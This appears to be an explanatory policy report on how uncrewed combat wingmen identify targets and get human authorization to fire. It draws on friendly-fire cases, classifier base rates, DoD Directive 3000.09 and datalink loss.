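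When these methods fail, a pilot can fly close enough to identify the other aircraft by sight. This gives up the advantage of a long-range missile and may put the pilot within range of the other aircraft's weapons. An uncrewed wingman with a camera could go instead. This is one of the best uses for an uncrewed aircraft, provided the pilot gets a clear picture and has time to study it.

The US armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy. Someone has to combine the evidence and decide that it meets the standard in the rules of engagement before declaring the track hostile. Identifying an enemy still isn't permission to shoot. *Multi-service tactical brevity code*, a public list of military radio terms, defines a "bandit" as an aircraft positively identified as an enemy and adds that the word implies no authority to engage it.

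### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and the helicopters were carrying Kurdish representatives and officers from several countries. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, shows how several checks failed within a few minutes.

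The F-15 pilots found two slow aircraft on radar and interrogated them. The helicopters were using the wrong code in one IFF mode, and the president of the Air Force's investigation blamed this for the lack of a reply in that mode. A later Air Force analysis concluded that a reply should have appeared anyway with the settings the pilots described, and GAO agreed. Nobody could explain the missing reply in the encrypted mode either. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said the first encrypted check had been positive. Nine days later, the pilot testified that the friendly reply had lasted only a second and called it an "anomaly."

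Meanwhile, an E-3 radar aircraft was receiving friendly IFF replies from the same helicopters. The replies began intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown and were continuous for two minutes. The E-3's crew had put "friendly helicopter" tags on their screens when the Black Hawks entered the zone, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown aircraft to the E-3, but nobody aboard told them that friendly helicopters were there. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the E-3's screens for the crew to tell them apart.

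The pilots then went to look at the helicopters, as the rules required. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the second pilot for two or three, at speeds and distances that made them unlikely to see the American markings. The lead saw no Iraqi flag but took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, partly because they were in the middle of Iraq. When asked to confirm this, the second pilot didn't mention having seen them too briefly to identify them.

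The pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the E-3 who had the authority to stop the attack, but they didn't do so directly. The officer knew they were looking at the aircraft but didn't expect them to fire so soon. The pilots had no need to hurry, since the helicopters were slow and threatened nobody. One official told GAO that the fighters could have left to refuel and still caught the helicopters.

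Two pilots, a radar crew and an officer with authority to intervene therefore provided much less protection than their number suggests. Each could assume that someone else had better information. The best evidence was aboard the E-3, but the F-15 pilots made the decision. An uncrewed wingman could separate the evidence from the decision in the same way if its sensors held evidence that a target was friendly but its software sent the pilot only a conclusion. For example, a designer might filter out a friendly reply lasting one second as noise.

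### When the wingman is the sensor

A pilot whose own radar has found a target can change the radar's mode, interrogate the target again or turn for a better angle. If only an uncrewed wingman has detected it, the pilot may get a red symbol and perhaps a number such as "95%." The number could be based on a strong radar match, a weak match combined with a suspicious course, or little more than the target's failure to answer an interrogation. A human wingman could say "I only saw it for a second" if asked the right question, but an uncrewed one can report this only if engineers have included it in the message.

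*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) sets three conditions for meaningful human control over a collaborative combat aircraft. People must understand how its targeting system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize its choice of target. Showing the pilot only a symbol with a percentage does very little to help them scrutinize that choice, but showing everything would overload them.

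Hayhurst and colleagues also worry about deception. An enemy could feed false signals to a wingman's sensors, and the wingman's software might treat them as real. Engineers could add tests for false data, but if every aircraft used the same tests, an enemy could learn to make signals that pass them. Their article is mainly about electronic warfare drones, but a wingman choosing a target for a missile would have the same weakness.

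#### One aircraft on two tracks

To build a fused track, software has to match the sensor reports that describe the same aircraft. A one-degree error in direction becomes a sideways error of about 1.4 kilometers at a range of 80 kilometers, so two sensors tracking the same aircraft will rarely report exactly the same position. The software therefore allows for some difference between reports, but allowing too much may merge a friendly aircraft with a hostile one nearby, while allowing too little will make one aircraft appear as two.

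The extra track may endanger friendly aircraft. For example, a friendly F-16 might reply to the pilot's interrogation and appear on the display as a friend. The wingman has also detected the F-16, but jamming has disrupted the wingman's navigation, so its report is two kilometers off. The software then shows a second aircraft beside the first, one that has never answered an interrogation. If the pilot orders an attack on this second aircraft, the wingman could fire at the F-16.

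Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. Two wingmen with the same recognition software and the same catalog tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At worst, one wingman's identification passes through the network, returns by another route and is counted as independent confirmation. The software can prevent this by recording which sensor each report came from. A pilot would also benefit from seeing that record, perhaps as a count of the independent sensors that contributed to a symbol.

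### How USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly," and then mistook the first for an anti-ship missile.

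Some of the equipment that should have corrected them was faulty. Link 16, the datalink on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors describe an IFF system that sometimes displayed old replies and sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks in the ships' shared radar network. That last fault resembles the problem with the hypothetical F-16 above, since a friendly reply is of little use if the software doesn't attach it to the right track. The sailors on duty didn't know the IFF system was failing, so they had no reason to suspect a fault when a reply was missing.

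Other sources of information were also impaired. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. A backup doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the main system, even if the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the investigators found that the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. They also concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent," as quoted by Task & Purpose, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

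The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes people more than equipment. It blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The criticism is fair, because the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. But more training is of limited help when nobody knows a screen is wrong. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The Air Force wants to update the software on all its wingmen at once, which could spread a similar fault just as widely.

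Both the 1994 pilots and the cruiser's crew treated a missing reply as stronger evidence than it was. A wingman's display could help by distinguishing "no reply" from "interrogator not working" and showing how old the last reply is.

### What a 95 percent score means

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories, such as hostile and not hostile. A hypothetical classifier might flag 95 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flag 5 percent of all others. The probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile also depends on the share of aircraft that are hostile, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

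If 10 percent of tracks are hostile, then out of 1,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900. That makes 140 flagged tracks, of which 95 are hostile. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the same result:

P(hostile | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 68%.

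| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks flagged, per 1,000 | Other tracks flagged, per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Nearly one in three flagged tracks is a mistake in the middle row, compared with one in 20 in the bottom row, because the middle row has many more aircraft that the classifier can wrongly flag.

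A pilot who sees "95%" on a screen needs to know what it is a percentage of. It might be the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier catches, or the share of the aircraft it flagged as hostile in testing that really were, which would also be 95 percent if half the test aircraft were hostile. The pilot wants the chance that this particular flagged aircraft is hostile, which would be only 68 percent in airspace where one track in ten is hostile.

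The share of aircraft that are hostile may be high near an enemy air base and very low an hour later, when the formation is flying home among other returning aircraft. Software could adjust the score for this change, but someone would have to estimate the share, and an enemy raid could make the estimate wrong within minutes. The display should at least show the estimate used to calculate the score. A pilot who knows that forty friendly jets are returning along the same route could then see that the score doesn't account for them.

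A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). If 10 percent of tracks are hostile, one flag raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9, or 68 percent. An independent second flag from an equally good classifier raises them to 361 to 9, or about 98 percent. If the second flag is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 68 percent, but software that treats the two as independent will still display 98 percent.

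The 95 and 5 percent figures also apply only to aircraft like the ones in the tests. Enemy pilots will try to make their aircraft look different, and some friendly aircraft may have damage or unfamiliar equipment that changes their radar echo. Even a pilot who trusts the software exactly as much as its test results justify can be misled by its score for an aircraft unlike those tested.

### Friendly fire in 2026

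Friendly fire has destroyed at least three more US fighters, and probably four, since the Navy released its Gettysburg findings in December 2025. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six people aboard survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, and people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three as friendly-fire losses.

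The former fighter pilot who spoke to the magazine found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. The pilot inferred that the shots came from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles, because all six people survived. If so, the attacker may have been close enough to identify the target by sight. But Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

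Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that Iranian pilots later claimed two of their F-5s had entered Kuwait and caused the confusion. The pilots were speaking on state television, had a motive to take credit, and placed the shootdown on March 1. Still, if the F-5s did enter Kuwait, a Kuwaiti pilot could have come to expect Iranian jets in the area and might then have needed less evidence to identify a jet as Iranian.

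In the latest case, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot ejected and is in good condition. People familiar with the incident believe the other aircraft was also an F-16 and that both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*).

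Two F-16s from the same air force should be able to recognize each other's transponders, so the crash could turn out to be a striking failure of identification. But "incorrect targeting" could also mean that a pilot correctly identified a drone and the missile then tracked the F-16 instead. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it isn't clear whether anything hit the jet directly. The full investigation is still under way.

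Nobody has reported that an uncrewed wingman was involved in these losses, but wingmen could easily be shot down through similar mistakes. They are smaller than most fighters, and a crew under attack by drones and cruise missiles might mistake one for another incoming weapon. If a wingman's transponder failed, there would be nobody aboard to radio the crew and ask them to stop shooting.

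## How a wingman's missile shot is authorized

A missile shot from a collaborative combat aircraft takes about ten steps, from searching the sky to checking whether the missile hit. Under stated US policy, a human must do two of them, choosing the target and consenting to the shot. Software may do the rest, and a pilot could do both human steps with a single touch on a tablet.

### The steps of a shot

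The policy comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and a promise by the Air Force. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs US weapons that perform some functions without a person. The Air Force made its promise in July 2026, when it announced the first missile shot by a US CCA.

The table shows how both apply to a wingman that has just detected an unknown aircraft. It treats the wingman as a semi-autonomous weapon, which the directive defines as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The Air Force also describes its CCAs as semi-autonomous.

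| Step | What happens | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sensors look for aircraft | Software |
| Track | Repeated detections become a course and speed | Software |
| Identify | The evidence shows whether the aircraft is hostile | Software, unless the rules of engagement require a human |
| Choose the target | This aircraft becomes the one to attack | A human, under the directive |
| Choose the shooter and weapon | One wingman and one missile get the job | Software |
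| Position | The wingman flies to where its missile can reach the target | Software |
| Consent | The wingman receives permission to fire | A human, under the Air Force's promise |
| Release | The missile leaves the wingman | Software, including the exact moment |
| Guide the missile | Corrections go to the missile until its own radar finds the target | Software |
| Assess | Sensors show whether the target is still flying | Software |

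The directive lists jobs that software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, timing the shot, and guiding the missile at the end of its flight. The list omits choosing the shooter, getting into position and assessing the result, but its wording makes clear that other jobs are allowed too.

The directive requires the operator to select the target, but not to identify it independently. A pilot who touches a red symbol and orders an attack has selected a target, even if software alone classified it as hostile. The rules of engagement for a particular war could require more, for example that a person declare each track hostile.

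A pilot or operator can consent to the shot before or after the wingman gets into position. An order to attack gives consent in advance, but in Australia's MQ-28 shot, the operator consented after the aircraft was in position, according to Boeing. A target flying at 950 kilometers per hour covers about 16 kilometers in a minute, so if a pilot consents a minute before release, the target may turn back before the missile is launched.

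Even if the pilot chooses the right target, the missile could hit the wrong one. The AIM-120, the missile in both US tests, switches on its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight and homes in on what it finds. The directive counts this kind of missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. If corrections to the missile stop 20 seconds before the seeker switches on, a target at the same speed can be more than 5 kilometers from where it was at the last correction. A friendly aircraft might be closer to that spot, and the missile could hit it instead.

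### What the Air Force has disclosed about its two live shots

On July 15, 2026, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, gave the fullest account in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). He said the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed."

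The target was digital, meaning it existed only as data. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile came off the aircraft and "was tracking the target." A digital target can't reflect a radar pulse, so the missile was presumably following position data it received. Wilsbach declined to give more details, citing operational security.

D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay at a digital target in November, over the Navy's China Lake range. The YFQ-44A can carry missiles only under its wings. Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles internally helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small, which could determine whether it survives close to the enemy.

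#### Where the operator was

Neither the Air Force's July release nor Anduril's statement gives the operator's location. The operator was probably on the ground, since no F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight until October. Rogoway's account of the November shot doesn't give the operator's location either.

Anduril called the July shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike." This could mean that the target was beyond the reach of the aircraft's own sensors, so its track had to come from somewhere else, or that the operator sent orders through a relay, such as a satellite. Only the use of a relay would be evidence of how far a wingman can be from the person who authorizes its shots.

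#### What the operator saw and approved

The Air Force and Anduril did not describe the operator's screen in their July statements. It may have shown a single symbol or a detailed list of evidence. The difference would hardly have mattered in this test, because there was only one digital target over a test range and everyone involved knew what it was.

Going by Shushnar's account, the operator approved an attack on one particular target. It isn't clear whether the order to engage also authorized the missile's release, or whether the aircraft got into position and then sent the operator a request for permission to fire. If there was only one order, the software decided when to shoot, whereas a second order would have given the operator a chance to reconsider.

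Before both shots, the Air Force flew each type of aircraft with inert missiles. According to the service, these flights checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon and confirmed that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. This matters because the operator's consent is no safeguard if the aircraft can fire without it or fire the wrong missile. The flights did not test whether the command itself was correct.

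Reports disagree about whether the July missile had a warhead. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to yellow and brown bands on the missile in the Air Force's photograph, which normally mark an explosive warhead and fuel. Either way, the missile had a working motor. A warhead would not have changed how the shot was approved, but it would have made a mistake more dangerous.

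The two tests showed that a CCA can receive an operator's order and then launch a missile from under a wing or from a bay. They barely covered the earlier steps of a shot, because nobody had to find the target in a crowded sky or decide whether it was friendly or hostile.

### "Exclusively" human and "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters"

The U.S. Air Force said in its July release that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator." In the same release, Gen. Dale White, who oversees some of the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said the tests showed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

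The two statements use nearly the same words for what a CCA will not do and what it can do. They are compatible if the "decision" is separate from the "sequence", which depends on what the pilot's parameters describe.

Suppose the statements describe how to carry out one shot. The pilot picks a target aircraft and approves an attack on it with one missile, within the next 60 seconds, as long as the target stays north of a certain line. The software flies the wingman into range, chooses the moment and fires. If the target crosses back over the line or the minute runs out, the approval lapses. On this reading the statements agree, because a human decides whether to shoot and at whom, and software works out the rest. Crewed fighters already work a little like this, since electronics carry out a short sequence after the pilot presses a button and before the missile leaves.

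The parameters could instead describe the target. For example, the wingman could have standing permission to fire at any aircraft that enters a certain area in the next 20 minutes and that the wingman's software rates as at least 95 percent likely to be hostile. No human would have looked at the particular aircraft or decided to fire the missile. On this reading the statements conflict, at least if "exclusively" has its ordinary meaning.

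Under a standing permission, the wingman's software decides whether to fire at each aircraft. The Air Force could reply, with some justification, that the pilot made the decision earlier by granting the permission. Commanders have long set conditions in advance, for example by declaring a zone in which pilots may fire at any aircraft that meets a certain standard. In such a zone, however, a human pilot still makes the decision about each aircraft.

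The difference grows with the number of friendly aircraft in the area. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of friendly aircraft as hostile and ten fly through, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming the errors are independent. A pilot who has to choose each target has a chance to notice the mistake before the wingman fires, but under the standing permission the wingman fires without that check.

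White probably meant the narrower kind of parameters. The July test had one target and one order to engage it, and the Air Force called human oversight "a foundational principle" of the program. But it didn't list the parameters a pilot may set. Congress has good reason to ask for that list, because White's sentence could equally describe a future wingman with a standing permission.

### Which forms of consent make a weapon autonomous

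The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It chiefly requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "in the loop." When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

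The standard is vague so that it can cover very different situations. A ship's crew defending against twenty incoming missiles can't study each one, while planners choosing a building to bomb may have days, and it would be strange to demand the same amount of judgment from both. But the vagueness also lets a program meet the standard with almost any arrangement its reviewers accept. The standard also allows commanders to exercise this judgment, and they may do so before takeoff, when nobody yet knows which aircraft the wingmen will meet.

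The definitions are more precise. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version used "human operator" instead of "operator." The change has little effect, since the new version defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

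The table sorts the main forms of release consent by these definitions. In the example, two FQ-44s with one missile under each wing fire all four missiles at two hostile aircraft.

| Form of consent | What the pilot approves | Approvals during the fight | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | This missile, at this aircraft, now | 4 | Semi-autonomous |
| One target | An attack on this aircraft; software decides when to fire and how often | 2 | Semi-autonomous |
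| One group | An attack on this pair of aircraft | 1 | Semi-autonomous |
| Standing permission | Attacks on any aircraft that meets set conditions | 0, after one beforehand | Autonomous |
| Veto over the software's targets | Nothing, unless the pilot objects | 0 | Autonomous, "operator-supervised" |

The directive distinguishes between approving an attack on a group of targets and giving standing permission to attack. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if the pilot approves four missiles at once and doesn't control when each one launches. The Air Force's promise about the "decision to release" sounds stricter, but the service might count a single order to attack a pair of targets as the decision to release all four missiles.

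When a wingman will fire unless the pilot vetoes the shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target and autonomous if the software did, however easy the veto is to use. For example, the weapon is semi-autonomous if the pilot selects an aircraft and the wingman then announces that it will fire in five seconds unless told otherwise. Letting the software choose the target also seems to break the Air Force's promise, since the pilot could only cancel a decision the software had made.

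#### When a group stops being a group

The directive's example of a specific target group is a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class or a type of target, such as one model of fighter, doesn't count. An order to "attack those four" is therefore semi-autonomous, while "attack any Su-35" is autonomous.

A group of targets can change after the pilot selects it. Suppose a pilot orders two wingmen to attack a flight of four. The four split up, two of them pass close to another pair, and the wingmen lose their tracks. When the tracks return, the software has to work out which four of the six aircraft the pilot selected. If it gets one wrong, it may fire at an aircraft that nobody selected, even though the weapon is classified as semi-autonomous.

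An order to attack everything inside a box on the map is harder to classify. If the box contains four aircraft that the pilot can see on the display, the order probably selects a specific group. But if the order also covers a fifth aircraft that flies in a minute later, it is a standing permission. The pilot could use the same gesture on the tablet for both orders. To distinguish them, the software could mark the four tracks when the pilot gives the order and ignore any others until the pilot adds them.

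The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. For a wingman, every approval would therefore need an expiry time and a geographic boundary. The directive doesn't set either, so the Air Force has to choose both, including whether an approval should last ten seconds or ten minutes.

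### Who has to review the weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

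At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and that there is a plan for realistic testing. At the second, they check that the operators' screens, training and tactics have been shown to allow that judgment. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

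A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to operate as an autonomous weapon. Officials must still document why it is exempt, test it rigorously and have lawyers review it. Its screen must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This rule is sensible for a wingman's tablet, but a screen could meet it while showing very little evidence about the target.

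Whether a CCA needs the senior review thus depends on its modes as well as on how pilots normally use it. If a company supplying the mission autonomy added a button for standing permission, the aircraft would gain an autonomous mode, even if its hardware stayed the same and squadrons had orders never to press the button. Because the Air Force plans to change software often, someone has to notice when an update moves the aircraft into another category.

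Letting a wingman choose its own targets may take only a small software change, since a program that can attack an aircraft the pilot has chosen could probably attack one it had chosen itself. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Such limits can still be effective, and the directive forbids field commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval. But an enemy or a reporter watching a wingman fly couldn't tell whether it needed a pilot to choose its targets.

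#### Exemptions for defense

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and two of the exemptions could apply to CCAs. Both cover only operator-supervised weapons, whose operator has a veto, and only against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

The first exemption covers local defense of crewed platforms against attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in large numbers. It best fits the defense of ships and bases, and may have been written for that, but a wingman that shoots down missiles heading for an E-7A might also qualify. The second exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, and doesn't require the attack to be sudden or large. It could apply to a wingman that fires at a drone attacking another wingman.

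A crewed enemy fighter is a harder case because it is equipment, but destroying it may kill its crew. It is also unclear how far local defense extends in the air, where a fighter 80 kilometers away may be a threat within two minutes. Under a broad interpretation, the Air Force could give wingmen standing permission to protect a formation without sending the design to the three officials. Doing so would still conflict with its July promise, which has no exception for defense.

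An "operator-supervised" weapon is designed so that its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The definition doesn't require the operator to be watching at the time, so a wingman could qualify even while the pilot directing it was turning hard to avoid a missile.

Outsiders can't easily find out how the Pentagon has classified the CCA under the directive. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Secrecy about a missile's range is easy to justify, but it is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning that three officials had reviewed a wingman or that no such review was required.

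### The revision ordered in June 2026

The January 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It was dated June 5, so the deadline was September 3. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

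Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to the pace. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might cause it by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

Congress has been working on its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a shorter House version. The House version tells the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves it more freedom to decide the contents. Neither bill was certain to pass the full Congress.

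There are good reasons to revise the directive. Its 2023 text predates the first flight of either CCA, and its definitions work best for a single weapon with a single operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That approach would suit a shot in which one aircraft's software identifies the target, another program assigns a wingman to it, and the wingman fires. Each program might count as semi-autonomous when examined separately, even though the pilot approves a target that software found, identified and recommended.

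Just Security's article argues for a smaller change: tighter definitions that better cover different kinds of target groups. For CCAs, the most useful addition might be a sentence on whether an aircraft can join a "specific target group" after the pilot has approved the attack. If it can, a wingman could attack newcomers to a formation and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, without senior review. If it can't, the pilot would have to approve each newcomer, perhaps with very little time to look at it.

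## What a wingman does when its link is jammed or lost

A pilot can choose a collaborative combat aircraft's target, or call off its attack, only while messages get through. A wingman has lost link when it can no longer exchange messages with whoever directs it. Engineers and commanders must decide before takeoff what its software should do if that happens. In the Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Penney called for resilient connections and "comm-out" contingency plans. The US Air Force does not appear to have published such plans for the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

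### How links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the wingman's radio is listening to. If the antennas are alike, the strength of the jamming compared with the fighter's signal is

(jammer's power ÷ fighter's power) × (distance to the fighter ÷ distance to the jammer)².

When the wingman is 40 kilometers from its fighter and 200 from the jammer, the jammer needs 25 times the fighter's power to match the fighter's signal at the wingman. If the wingman flies toward the enemy until it is 120 kilometers from both, the jammer needs only as much power as the fighter. Jam-resistant radios can work through much more noise than this, but the link still gets worse as the wingman approaches the enemy, when the pilot is most likely to be deciding about a shot.

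Jamming can also break the link in only one direction. The noise may drown out orders at the wingman's receiver while the fighter, farther from the jammer, still receives the wingman's signals clearly. The pilot would still see the wingman's position reports and might not realize that the wingman never received an order to hold fire. A display that shows whether the wingman received each order would help.

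A wingman can also lose contact without being jammed. A mountain can block the signal, and so can the wingman's own body when it banks steeply, though that usually lasts only seconds. The wingman may fly beyond the radio horizon, or the enemy may shoot the fighter down. The pilot may also stop transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can use radio signals to locate a stealthy aircraft. In all these cases the wingman's radio receives nothing, so its software can't easily distinguish a planned silence from the loss of the fighter. It helps if the pilot can announce a silence beforehand, for example by telling the wingman to expect no messages for ten minutes.

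The software also needs a rule for how long to wait before it treats the link as lost. Suppose the fighter sends a short signal every second and one in ten goes missing at random. A wingman that declares the link lost after three missing signals in a row would do so wrongly about three times an hour. If it waits for five, that happens about once in 30 hours. In practice, missing signals come in bunches, so the difference would be smaller, and the extra two seconds also delay the response to a real failure.

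### The radios used with wingmen

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger over BANSHEE, a tactical datalink for groups of drones. L3Harris' *BANSHEE Advanced Tactical Data Link Transceiver* (2025) advertises resistance to jamming, short delays and mesh networking, in which radios can pass on each other's messages. A wingman that loses its direct link to the fighter might therefore still receive orders through another wingman. BANSHEE can work with antennas that transmit in all directions, so it isn't necessarily a directional link.

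A directional link concentrates its signal in a narrow beam. A beam 10 degrees across covers only about one five-hundredth of all possible directions, so an enemy outside it receives much less of the signal, although some always leaks out to the sides. Collins has demonstrated a directional link that sent video and control data from a small jet to a receiver on the ground with "minimal detection," according to the company's statement in FlightGlobal. It is easy to keep a beam on a ground receiver but harder to maintain one between two jets turning hard, and if one jet loses the other, it has to search for the other jet before the link can resume.

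General Atomics and BAE Systems have also used Link 16, the network for sharing positions, to control the MQ-20 drone's electronic warfare equipment, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. Link 16 is convenient because many aircraft already carry it, but they usually transmit over it in all directions.

Satellites can link a wingman to a controller beyond the horizon. General Atomics used low-orbit satellites to connect a parked F-35 to a flying MQ-20. A signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel up to a satellite 550 kilometers overhead and back down. Through a satellite in the much higher geostationary orbit, it takes about a quarter of a second, during which a jet flying at 950 kilometers per hour covers 63 meters. Neither delay matters much for an order to attack, though routing the message through ground stations can add more.

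| Link | Range | Delay | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANSHEE | To the radio horizon, or farther through other radios | Short, according to L3Harris | Depends on the antenna |
| Directional link | To the radio horizon | Short, unless it has to search for the receiver | Hard outside the beam |
| Link 16 | To the radio horizon, or farther with a relay | Includes waiting for a turn to transmit | Easier, since it usually transmits in all directions |
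| Low-orbit satellites | Far beyond the horizon | At least a few milliseconds, plus routing | Harder from below, since the beam points upward |

Jamming and limited power can make the usable range much shorter than the distance to the horizon.

A wingman would be safer with several links. ASDNews' *BBN Technologies unveils autoswitching system that keeps critical data alive* (2026) describes a system, developed with Air Force Research Laboratory funding, that automatically selects the best available link, from satellites to low-power radios. This should work well against a jammer that covers only some frequencies, but it can't help if the person directing the wingman has been killed.

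### What the wingman can do without new orders

The table gives the main options and the closest published test of each.

| Behavior | When it makes sense | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The break is short, or the task needs no new decision | Testers cut VISTA's datalink during a simulated ground attack in 2017 |
| Hold in a safe area | The link may soon return | An F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to fly an air patrol |
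| Rejoin the fighter | The wingman knows where the fighter is | VISTA rejoined its lead after an attack in 2015 |
| Accept another controller | Someone else can still reach it | An operator aboard an E-7A took control of two MQ-28s in flight |
| Go home | The break is long or fuel is low | Many remotely controlled aircraft already do this |
| Defend itself | An enemy is attacking it | Software rerouted an aircraft around threats in July 2026 |

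Of the tests with wingmen and surrogates, only the 2017 one is known to have involved a deliberate break in the link. The others show that an aircraft can perform the behavior when someone is there to order or stop it.

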